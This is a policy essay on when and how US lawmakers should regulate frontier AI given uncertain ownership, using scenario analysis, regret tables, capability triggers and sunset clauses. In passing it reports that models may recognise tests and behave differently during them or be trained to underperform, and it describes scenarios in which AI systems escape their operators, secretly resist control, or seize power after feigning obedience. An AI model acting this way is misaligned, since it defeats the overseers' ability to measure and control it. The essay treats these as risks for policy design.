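Preemption has a particular drawback when speed matters, because the states have so far legislated faster than Congress. If a federal rule preempted state laws for three years and proved inadequate in the first, the states could not fill the gap until the three years ended or Congress acted again. At the current rate, AI's time horizon could grow a thousandfold in that period. Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. Companies reasonably object to complying with many different state laws, but a strong federal law would address this better than one without substantive requirements.

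Members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Supporters will have to reintroduce any that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though states will probably keep their differing laws.

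### What lawmakers learned and what they did with it

Waiting did produce information. In 2025 a warning about AI and hacking was largely a forecast, but by the summer of 2026 officials had test results. They also learned that a developer might cancel a flawed model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But this information came mostly from companies and voluntary testers, and the companies could decide how much to release. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of its research to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, but lawmakers could not check most of the support for those conclusions.

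Measurement was also slow. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it did not publish results from harder tasks until November. At METR's doubling time, the horizon would have more than tripled between those dates.

Lawmakers learned much less about ownership than about hacking. Between 2025 and the end of 2026, politicians added public stakes of 5% and 50% to the possible outcomes without ruling out private ownership or a national project. In the licensing example, waiting was worthwhile only if the legislature had a better than even chance of learning who would own AI. A legislature that began waiting in 2025 to find this out would have learned little by December 2026.

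Claude Mythos Preview's hacking results led to something like a rule. About two months later, Trump signed an order that deals mainly with cyber defence. The executive branch can evidently act in weeks when it uses powers it already has. The White House also influenced when companies released their models in summer 2026, although it had published no standard for doing so. A compulsory rule would probably need the agreement of Congress, which had passed nothing eight months after the results.

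Eight months is a short time for Congress to pass a law, and not passing one can be a deliberate choice. Some members had seen the evidence and thought existing law and voluntary testing were enough. But the proposals ranged from voluntary testing to a permanent ban, which suggests that members disagreed about what the evidence called for. More hacking results would not settle that disagreement.

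Any federal licence would also need an agency to run it. The government already had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which in May announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. Its parent agency later took the announcement down, according to CIO Dive. Trump's order put the Treasury in charge of a clearing house for software vulnerabilities. Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected that the Treasury specialises in neither AI nor cybersecurity, and blamed earlier cuts to the cybersecurity agencies. Cuts in a single budget can leave a government unable to regulate, and rehiring the experts may take years.

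### How much evidence to require

The "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* leaves open how much evidence is enough. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They recommend, among other things, that governments encourage testing before release, require more transparency from developers, and protect outside researchers who look for faults. They worry that laws based on hype could burden useful work and fail to address real dangers.

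Stephen Casper and his co-authors agree in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that evidence is irreplaceable, but they think a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. They cite tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s, which called for more evidence to delay regulation. They set out 15 goals for regulation that would help society find and study AI risks, and conclude that the United States, the European Union, China and four other countries could all do more to pursue them.

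Both papers call for governments to obtain more evidence, by law if necessary, so they are closer than their titles suggest. They differ more over what a government should do while evidence is limited. Bommasani and colleagues worry mainly about a badly aimed rule, while Casper and his co-authors emphasise the risks that nobody has yet been able, or willing, to study.

The standard of proof for an AI rule should depend on the rule's cost and the harm it would prevent. If a rule costs *C* and would prevent a harm of *H*, it is worth adopting when the probability of the harm is above *C*/*H*. For illustration, a reporting rule that costs 1 and would prevent a harm of 100 is worth adopting when that probability is above 1%, while a ban that costs 60 and would prevent the same harm is worth adopting only when it is above 60%. This supports Casper and his co-authors on disclosure and Bommasani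 and colleagues on strict prohibitions. It also explains how Amodei could support transparency in 2025 and a power to block models in 2026 without contradicting himself.

The calculation is harder for loss of control over AI. Lawmakers cannot use cases of successful hacking, however many there are, to estimate how likely a model is to escape its owner's control, and the best evidence might come only with the disaster. If they demand the same direct proof of this danger as they do for hacking, they have in effect decided not to regulate it in advance.

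### How settled ownership can raise the cost of later rules

As it becomes clearer who will own advanced AI, more people know exactly what they would lose from a new rule. Suppose a testing rule would cost five developers $200 million each and would be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The rule is worth having, because its benefits total $3 billion and its costs $1 billion. But each developer could sensibly spend up to $200 million to stop it, while no citizen would spend more than $10 to support it. Before anyone knows which companies will lead, nobody has $200 million at stake. The leading companies of 2026 are already known, but those of 2035 may not be.

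Industry lobbying may have weakened Trump's executive order on AI cyber threats. He planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of early access, but the final version gave it 30 (Washington Technology, 2026, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*). Trump told reporters only that he disliked parts of the draft (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*). His administration already opposed heavy regulation, so he might have weakened the order without any calls. Some companies also lobby for stricter rules, and Anthropic plans to put substantial money behind its proposals for them.

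Selling shares to the public, as Anthropic recently did according to Newsroom America, widens the group that a rule could hurt. The economist Gordon Tullock described the resulting problem in 1975, using taxi licences as an example. When a city limits the number of taxis, the first licence holders make large profits. Later drivers must buy a licence at a price that includes those profits, so they earn only an ordinary living and would lose heavily if the city removed the limit.

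People who buy AI shares similarly pay for the profits they expect under today's rules. Suppose a company is worth $900 billion and a strict licensing law would reduce that by 5%, or $45 billion. If Congress passes the law before the company sells shares to the public, the founders and early investors bear the loss. If Congress waits, pension funds and small savers bear some of it, and they may complain to their representatives. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the November elections, according to Smith. The elections were probably not the only cause, but legislators who have just seen such a fall may be reluctant to risk another.

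A rule can also be harder to enforce when customers depend on the model. Trump's order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. This should make them safer, but if a regulator later found one of those models dangerous, withdrawing it could leave the same hospitals and banks exposed to cyberattacks. Dependence does not always protect a supplier, since the Pentagon punished Anthropic while the armed forces were relying on Claude. The government could do that partly because it could keep using Claude in the meantime, whereas a safety regulator would have to stop everyone from using a dangerous model.

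A state that owns part of an AI company also loses money when it regulates that company strictly. The US government already collects 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit through the federal corporate tax. If all after-tax profits went to shareholders, a 5% stake would raise the government's share to about 25 cents, and a 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents. The conflict of interest is therefore fairly small under the plan OpenAI reportedly discussed, and large under Sanders's. Sanders would answer that his fund could use its votes to restrain the companies directly. That is true as long as the politicians who appoint the fund's board want restraint more than dividends.

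Experience with other public enterprises supports the worry. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned American facilities subject to the same clean air and drinking water laws. The public ones broke the laws significantly more often and were less likely to be penalized. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and a city's waterworks has little in common with an AI laboratory. If anything, though, a federal regulator should find it harder to punish a company in which the federal government owns shares than a facility owned by a local government.

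### When later rules are easier

Ownership can also settle in a way that helps regulators. It is easier to inspect four known laboratories than to write a definition that will still cover the right organisations in ten years. Tech Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have been audited under the June draft, and a regulator could get to know each of them well. A listed company also has to publish accounts and warn investors about its main risks. If the government owned voting shares in a company, it might obtain safety information from inside without waiting for a new law.

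Established companies sometimes want regulation, too. They may prefer one federal rule to many state ones, and a careful company benefits when its careless rivals must meet the same standard. Amodei reports that Anthropic's peers now agree with positions it has held for years. Their support makes a law easier to pass, but it may also lead to the law that suits them best. A few large owners are therefore easier to regulate only while the government remains independent of them.

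A crisis can speed up a law that legislators have resisted for years. In 1933, supporters of stricter drug regulation introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate, where it made little progress. In autumn 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing it for safety. The following June, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress could move quickly partly because it had been arguing over drafts for five years.

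Waiting for a disaster worked fairly well for drugs because the government could still seize most of the remaining bottles. It would not work for a model whose weights were already on thousands of private computers, or for a system that nobody could shut down. Laws written in an emergency can also go too far. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks, giving the government surveillance powers that critics were still fighting many years later. After an AI disaster, the government might take over the company responsible, and a licensing bill drafted for private laboratories would then no longer fit.

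## Testing a policy against several futures

Before voting on a licensing bill for private laboratories, a legislature can work out how the bill would perform if the government took the laboratories over, or if anyone could download equally capable models. The usual method is scenario analysis. An analyst chooses the uncertainties that matter most to the decision, combines them into a few distinct futures, and assesses how each candidate policy would perform in each one. The analyst then looks for the futures in which a policy fails, and lists early signs of each future.

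Scenario analysts ask what a policy would achieve if a particular future came about, and leave forecasters to estimate how likely that future is. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from Convergence Analysis, recommends using scenarios alongside forecasts because scenarios prepare decision-makers for more than one outcome. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin argues that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that exploring several futures makes unwelcome surprises less likely. One policy rarely does best in every future, so a legislature choosing between policies usually still has to estimate how likely each future is.

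Analysts need a good deal of judgement to narrow many possible futures to a few. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British officials, explains how the office and more than 70 experts built its first set of scenarios in 2023. They picked five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. The 2026 set also has five scenarios but uses six uncertainties.

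### Robust decision making and adaptive pathways

In robust decision making, analysts use a computer to test a policy against hundreds or thousands of futures instead of four or five. Lempert, Popper and Bankes set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, with sustainable development as their example. They asked which actions today would serve people's long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. Analysts simulate a policy under many combinations of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it fails, change the policy to cope with them, and run it again. A robust policy does tolerably well in nearly all the futures, though it may not be the best policy in any of them.

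People who cannot agree on probabilities may still agree on the conditions under which a policy would fail. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that planners who insist on an accurate forecast first tend either to become gridlocked over each other's assumptions or to produce an overconfident plan that fails when the forecast is wrong.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot and her co-authors, added a way to plan the order of decisions and illustrated it with water management in the Dutch part of the Rhine delta. Planners first work out the conditions in which each measure would stop meeting its goal, which the paper calls an adaptation tipping point. For example, a dyke may protect a town until the sea has risen by half a metre, and planners don't need to know which year that will happen. They then map which measures they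 could switch to at each tipping point, and which early choices would rule out later ones.

A licence for frontier developers also has a tipping point, because it keeps a dangerous ability from spreading only until open-weight models catch up. Suppose the ability is breaking into hospital networks, and hospitals need nine months to strengthen their defences. The licence no longer gives them enough time once open-weight models are less than nine months behind. A government could set the tipping point at nine months now and prepare the next measure, perhaps emergency funding for hospital security, without predicting when it will need that measure.

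### What published scenarios assume about ownership

The Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030 differ in who holds the leading systems and whether those systems obey.

| Scenario | Who holds the leading systems | Whether the systems obey |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | American developers with a narrow lead | Mostly, with occasional surprises |
| Open Frontier | Many companies and countries, with open-weight models nearly as capable | Often, but some escape their operators |
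| Augmented Growth | Several American companies, under government influence | Generally |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies, with open-weight models about 18 months behind | Generally |
| Take-Off | A public-private partnership in the United States and a nationalised industry in China | The leading system secretly resists control |

Only one of these scenarios, Take-Off, has a state-led project, and in it the leading system is out of control. Testing a policy against this set would show how the policy would work if a government's system disobeyed, but not whether it could restrain a government whose system reliably obeyed. A government with an obedient system may be the greater danger to citizens, and it needs its own scenario.

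The office also left out any new British policy, so that officials could test their own ideas against a fixed background. That is reasonable for Britain, which has little say over who owns American companies. The US Congress could not treat that background as fixed, because its laws may determine who owns those companies.

*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, covers more forms of ownership in five scenarios with two endings each. In "Big AI", five American companies dominate, and in one ending they suspend their services in Europe to get it to weaken its regulation. In "Arms race", the US government and three laboratories build AI in secret in government-owned data centres, while China merges its companies into a state consortium. In one ending of "Plateau", a research group removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, and criminals use the modified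 model for a wave of automated hacking. In one ending of "Take-off", AI systems seize power after only pretending to obey.

The Centre for Future Generations built these futures from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest. These give 512 combinations, so the think tank discarded most of them. It says it dropped the future in which capable open-weight models spread and hardly anyone misuses them because it thought policymakers had more to learn from cases of misuse, not because it considered that future improbable. A ban on publishing weights will therefore look better against these scenarios than it should. A lawmaker who used them to assess such a ban would have to add the missing future.

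Other exercises vary only how capable AI becomes. In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They thought all four were plausible, based on information up to October 2025. Progress in 2026 has already exceeded the first scenario, in which capabilities stay much as they were.

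Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, draws on the OECD's work to propose rules for ministries, courts and other public bodies. These bodies would monitor what AI can do, tighten their controls automatically if certain abilities or incidents appeared, and review the arrangements every three to six months. Xavier wants the rules to work whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates, and they probably would for an agency that buys AI from a company. But Xavier doesn't consider how the rules would change if the government owned the company. An agency might be reluctant to suspend a system that its own government had built.

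Mengesha's proposal relies more openly on private ownership. A public authority would publish a library of possible crises, and AI laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for responding to them. Organisations with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond. These incentives suit private laboratories, which are central to Mengesha's scheme. They would have little effect on a state laboratory, and people running downloaded models would not file plans at all. Plans from hospitals and power companies would still be useful whoever owned the AI.

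### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares two ownership arrangements. In one, several Western projects compete to build AGI. In the other, a single project replaces them and works closely with the US government. The research note considers how moving to a single project would affect racing, theft and the concentration of power.

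A single project would end most racing between Western companies. Regulation could also reduce that racing, though, and companies sometimes compete to appear safer. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might merge its own projects in response, and American leaders who had justified the single project as a way to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

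The effect on theft is also unclear. One project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it grew much bigger than the separate projects would have been, it would have more staff and buildings to protect.

Forethought is more confident that merging the projects would concentrate power. The public would have no rival supplier, and fewer independent experts could discover that someone had secretly trained the model to serve their own interests. The government could let companies sell access to the project's models, or forbid the project to lobby politicians. However, a very powerful project could ignore such rules, whereas competing companies must sell good services to survive.

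Forethought finds it very unclear whether a single project would be better, but its best guess is that the merger would do more harm than good by concentrating power. This guess is most convincing if the systems obey, because whoever runs the project then gains the most. If nobody can reliably direct the systems, the merger's effect on racing matters more, and Forethought's evidence on that is evenly balanced.

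Given this uncertainty, Forethought prefers measures that help in both cases. Strong protection against the theft of model weights is probably one. Letting outside auditors look for hidden loyalties is another, though a single project with close ties to the president might refuse to admit them.

### Three policies in four futures

The published exercises do not compare the timing of rules across forms of ownership, so the table below does, using payoffs invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better. "Reporting with a trigger" means that developers report to the government now, and a licensing requirement takes effect automatically once a measured danger passes a level set in advance.

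| Policy | Few private owners, directable systems | State-run project | Many holders of open weights | Owners who cannot direct their systems | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence now | **80** | 10 | 10 | **60** | 40 | 40 |
| Reporting with a trigger | 65 | 40 | 30 | 45 | **15** | **45** |
| Wait | 50 | **50** | **40** | 0 | 60 | 35 |

Licensing works well if a few private companies own advanced AI, but it achieves little against a state project or freely copied weights. It also works well if owners cannot control their systems, because officials can stop a dangerous model before its release. A legislature that waits can write a law that fits a state project or open weights, and avoid passing one that doesn't, but waiting doesn't help if a system escapes control before the law passes.

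Regret is the gap between a policy's payoff in a given future and the payoff of the best policy for that future. Under a state-run project, licensing now yields 10 and waiting yields 50, so licensing now has a regret of 40. The trigger policy is not the best choice in any of the four futures, but its regret never exceeds 15. It also has the highest average payoff if all four futures are equally likely, and the highest worst-case payoff.

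Licensing now still beats the trigger policy if the futures that suit it are likely enough. It gains 15 when private owners can direct their systems and 15 when owners cannot, but loses 30 under a state project and 20 with open weights. If *p* is the combined probability of the two futures in which licensing gains, and the other two share the rest equally, licensing is better when

15*p* > 25(1 − *p*)

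which means *p* must exceed 62.5%. If the rest of the probability all went to open weights, the figure would be about 57%, and if it all went to a state project, about 67%. Two legislators who disagree about licensing can therefore set aside most of their other differences and argue about whether *p* is above roughly 60%.

A mistake near that boundary costs little. At a *p* of 65%, licensing is better than the trigger policy by only 1 on average.

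### Objections to the table

Anyone can get the answer they want by inventing suitable payoffs, so the analysis should test how wrong a number would have to be to change the answer. The most doubtful payoff is the 45 assigned to the trigger policy when owners cannot direct their systems. Some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them, so the trigger might never bring the licence into force. If this reduced the payoff to less than 25, licensing now would have the higher average payoff. If it reduced the payoff to less than 20, licensing now would also have the smaller maximum regret. A lawmaker who doubts that officials can measure loss of control therefore has a serious reason to license now.

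The answer also depends on which futures the analyst lists. Suppose someone splits the private future into three, with two, four or ten leading companies, and gives each the same payoffs. The average payoff rises to about 53 for licensing and about 52 for the trigger policy, so licensing ranks first although nothing about the world has changed. Splitting a future this way doesn't change a policy's largest regret, but adding another policy can. If the legislature also considered a constitutional limit on the state's use of AI, worth 110 under a state project and 10 elsewhere, every other policy would have higher regret under a state project. Waiting would then have the smallest largest regret, at 60, though its payoffs are the same as before. An analyst should report both measures and be suspicious when they rank different policies first. Here the legislature could also adopt the limit alongside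 the trigger policy, so it would make sense to test packages of rules.

Leaving out a future can do more damage than counting one twice. Britain's health department adapted the Government Office for Science's work by choosing three of its five scenarios, all with highly capable AI. It dropped Open Frontier, the only scenario in which open-weight models are about as good as the best closed ones. A hospital security plan could therefore pass all three tests without being tested against attackers who have nearly the best AI in the world. The table of four futures also has a gap, because it does not separate private owners who cannot control their systems from governments that cannot control theirs. A licence for private laboratories would be worth much less than 60 if governments owned the systems and could not control them.

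Analysts can add probabilities to a scenario analysis and find the point at which the decision changes. This addresses an objection from some critics, that scenario analysis gives unlikely futures as much weight as likely ones. A legislature that always minimised its largest regret, for example, might base its policy on a very unlikely disaster. For a legislator who sees a 25% chance of private owners with systems they can direct, waiting is better than the trigger policy only if the chance that owners cannot direct their systems is below about 7%. The legislator then only needs to judge whether that second chance is above or below about 7%.

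The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations declined to give their scenarios probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* gave a plateau 5%, steady progress 50% and acceleration 45%. It also separated 19 "no-regret" measures, which it recommends in all three cases, from 12 that are worth preparing only if progress continues or accelerates. Stated odds are easy to criticise, but without them readers may assume that the scenarios are equally likely. The institute's odds concern capability, however, and nobody has comparably good grounds for odds on ownership.

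A policy can also change how likely each future is, as in the earlier licensing example. If a costly licence moved 10 percentage points of probability from private ownership to a state project, the licence's average in the table would fall from 40 to 33, below the average for waiting. The Government Office for Science tells officials to ask whether their proposal makes some scenarios more likely, and American lawmakers should probably ask this first.

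Finally, a detailed story can seem more probable than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, even though a break must be at least as likely as an invasion and a break together. Readers can make the same error with AI scenarios because these combine many events. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of coming true in full.

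Readers can avoid being misled by a scenario's plot if they set it aside and consider only the ownership arrangement. A state takeover of the leading laboratories would affect a licensing bill in much the same way whether it followed a theft, a war scare or a bankruptcy. Writing two endings for each scenario, as the Centre for Future Generations did, also reminds readers that the same beginning can lead to different outcomes.

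### Early signs of which future is arriving

An early sign should be specific enough that people with different expectations can agree on whether it has appeared. The Centre for Future Generations defined its nine questions this specifically. It counts open-weight models as powerful once somebody publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. It counts the rivalry between the United States and China as an escalating race once both governments have nationalised companies, formed far-reaching partnerships with them or invested more than $10 billion in a project to get ahead. It counts research as automated once AI can make the whole process at least three times faster. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 is about double the earlier rate of progress, which is below that threshold, though the top of its plausible range reaches it.

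The scenarios are old enough to check against events. In "Plateau", progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, which METR's measurements contradict. "Arms race" was closer. In the second half of 2026, a company in that scenario shows American security officials a model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and the president responds by starting the secret project. In reality, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of such flaws, and President Trump responded with an order for voluntary testing. The technical forecast was good, but it did little to predict who would own the result. A lawmaker who wants to know whether a state project is coming should therefore track government actions as well as model capabilities.

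Governments may hide their AI projects. In the story, only about 200 people know of the American project at first, and outsiders learn of China's from satellite images of construction sites and from the silence of its leading researchers. Later, the laboratories release few new models. OpenAI was still releasing its leading models in November 2026, which is some evidence against a hidden takeover, though a secret project could run alongside ordinary products.

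For open weights, the most useful sign is how many months they lag behind the best closed models in each dangerous ability. They may be much closer behind in hacking than their general test scores suggest. Signs that models are hard to direct are more difficult to interpret. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was evidence both that the model was disobedient and that its managers were cautious. Similar cancellations by several developers, or worse results for newer models in reward-seeking tests, would give a lawmaker better reason to expect that owners will be unable to direct their systems.

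Even a clear sign may come too late if the legislature has yet to draft a bill, as California's experience suggests. The legislature would have a better chance of acting in time if it passed the law in advance and made the starting date depend on the measurement.

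## Rules built to change: triggers, review dates and expiry clauses

A legislature that doesn't know who will own advanced AI can still pass a law now that specifies how it will change. It can begin with a broad duty and add precise rules later, postpone the starting date, or make that date depend on a measurement. It can order regular reviews, let officials update the definitions, set an expiry date, or try a rule out on a small scale. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have used several of these devices.

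### Broad standards first, precise rules later

A precise law might require a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A broad standard might require whoever trains or runs a highly capable model to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. Companies know exactly what the precise law requires, but that law can become useless when the industry changes. The standard lasts longer because judges and regulators decide what reasonable care means in each new situation.

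In Obidzinski and Bruno Deffains's model, lawmakers can deal with uncertainty by waiting or by writing a less precise law. The less precise the law, the less they gain by waiting.

This gives the legislature a third option in the earlier licensing example, where a licence was worth 20 if adopted at once and 30 if the legislature waited. Suppose a broad standard costs 25 and yields 6 in the first period. In the second period, it yields 60 if the laboratories stay private and 30 if the state takes them over. The legislature can also add precise licensing rules in the second period for another 20, which raises that period's benefit under private ownership from 60 to 100.

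| Plan (illustrative) | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Precise licence now | 20 |
| Broad standard now, with no later changes | 26 |
| Wait, then adopt whichever law fits the owners | 32.5 |
| Broad standard now, then licensing rules if the laboratories stay private | **36** |

If the laboratories stay private, the last plan costs 45 in total, compared with 40 for a licence from the start. But the legislature spends the extra 20 only once it knows a licence will work.

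Broad standards suit uncertainty about who the owners will be, but they are weak against irreversible harm, because courts usually decide what care was reasonable only after something has gone wrong. They also leave much for companies to decide. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it "approaches" ten topics, including its danger thresholds and the security of its weights, and then to follow it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that the bill prescribed no particular standards for these disclosures. New York's slightly stricter law requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" much the same topics. A company could satisfy either law with modest promises and could weaken them later, as long as it published the change and its reasons within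 30 days.

### Later starting dates

The legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner argued in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (2007) that the timing of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines when people bear the burdens and receive the benefits. Rules about timing can also discourage lawmakers from serving themselves. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in congressional pay takes effect only after the next House election, so members who vote for a rise can't be sure of receiving it.

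If Congress passed an AI licensing law in 2027 that took effect in 2035, no company could be sure that the law would apply to it, which might weaken opposition. But the companies that ended up leading the industry would have years to persuade Congress to repeal it. Requirements that start years later are also easy to bargain away. An earlier version of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, according to an analysis from the California Legislature.

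New York's RAISE Act was originally due to take effect 90 days after it became law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union postponed a much larger set of duties. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and border control, were due on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the dates to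 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

One reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the technical standards explaining how to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* describes how the European Commission first proposed to link the start date to the availability of those standards. The final law uses fixed dates instead. Linking the two would have ensured that companies had guidance before their duties began, but it would also have given some control over the start date to the committees that write the standards, which include companies. Fixed dates remove that control, but if the standards are late again, the duties could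 begin before companies have guidance.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a new date doesn't change those demands. The delay also lets companies put more systems on the market that may never have to comply, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design.

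A later starting date works best when lawmakers know roughly how long preparations such as training auditors will take. It is much less useful for uncertainty about ownership, which won't end on a date lawmakers can predict.

### Computing and capability triggers

California and New York both cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵. Computing triggers like these work well when future ownership is uncertain, because a developer can estimate its computing before training starts and the same threshold applies equally to a company, a ministry or an international consortium.

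Fixed thresholds can become outdated as technology changes. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more models may cross a fixed threshold as computing improves and investment continues, so the law could reach many more developers than legislators intended. It could also miss dangerous models if better training methods reduce the computing they need. If, for illustration, the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028. In the act's findings, California's legislators accepted that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

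The main duties in both states apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, and whether a developer meets this threshold depends heavily on who owns it. A national project that sells nothing has no revenue, and neither does a private laboratory with billions in investment but no product. In California, such a laboratory would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it deployed. But it wouldn't need a safety framework or face the act's fines, which apply only to large developers.

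A capability trigger is closer to the danger. For example, a licence requirement might start once any model can break into a specified kind of network without help. But capability is hard to measure. A model may recognise the test, a developer may train a model to do well or badly on it, or models may become too capable for the test to measure, as when METR's older tasks stopped giving reliable results above 16 hours.

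Using several tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three independent tests detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and gives a false alarm for a safe one 10% of the time. If one positive result is enough to trigger the rule, a dangerous model triggers it 99% of the time, but a safe model also triggers it 27% of the time. If the law requires two positive results, these figures fall to 90% and 3%. But a model that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others, and then three tests are not much better than one.

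A statute can make outdated tests less of a problem by naming the danger and letting a technical body replace the tests. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026, does something similar for audits. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license private auditors and could revoke the licence of one that used obsolete methods, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

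The law also has to cover cases where nobody can measure the danger. The rule could start on a set date unless an independent body certifies that the danger is still below the threshold. A developer that refused to give testers access would then help trigger the rule instead of delaying it. Sometimes a rule would start unnecessarily, which is tolerable for a reporting duty but much more harmful for a ban.

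### Reviews and the power to update definitions

Someone must revise a threshold when it goes out of date, and the laws differ in whom they trust to do so.

| Law | When its duties start | Who can change the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The legislature, after yearly advice from a new state office, which can itself add reporting duties |
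| EU AI Act | In stages from 2025 to 2028 | The European Commission for the 10²⁵ figure, unless the Parliament or the Council objects |

California's Department of Technology must give its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. These are sensible criteria, but the department can only advise. SB 53 took nearly nine months to get from introduction to the governor's signature, and three more to take effect. At that pace, a recommendation made in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when AI's time horizon might be ten times as long. New York's office doesn't have to make its first report until 2028.

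A review duty costs little and suits slow changes, such as inflation in the revenue threshold. Like the registration step that cost 5 in the licensing example, it prepares a legislature to act without requiring it to. For faster changes, the legislature can delegate the power to update definitions. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cautiously lets the state office require more information from developers but gives it no express power to redefine whom the law covers.

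Delegation works badly if the official answers to the owner of the AI. A president in charge of a national AI project could press an official to raise the threshold until the project no longer had to comply. Congress would find this hard to stop, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single chamber cannot veto an official's decision. Both chambers would have to pass a resolution, which the president could veto. A statute could reduce the danger by letting officials extend its coverage on their own but requiring a vote of Congress to narrow it, though some harmless systems might then stay regulated for too long.

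### Sunset clauses and trial rules

A law with a sunset clause ends unless a majority of legislators renews it, whereas an ordinary law continues until a majority repeals it. A sunset clause suits a rule that may become useless, such as a licensing requirement for private laboratories when the state might take them over.

A useful law with an expiry clause may lapse because legislators are deadlocked. If a law must be renewed every three years and the chance of renewal is 80% each time, it has a 41% chance of surviving four renewals. In 2004 Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons expire, and supporters could not gather the votes to restore it.

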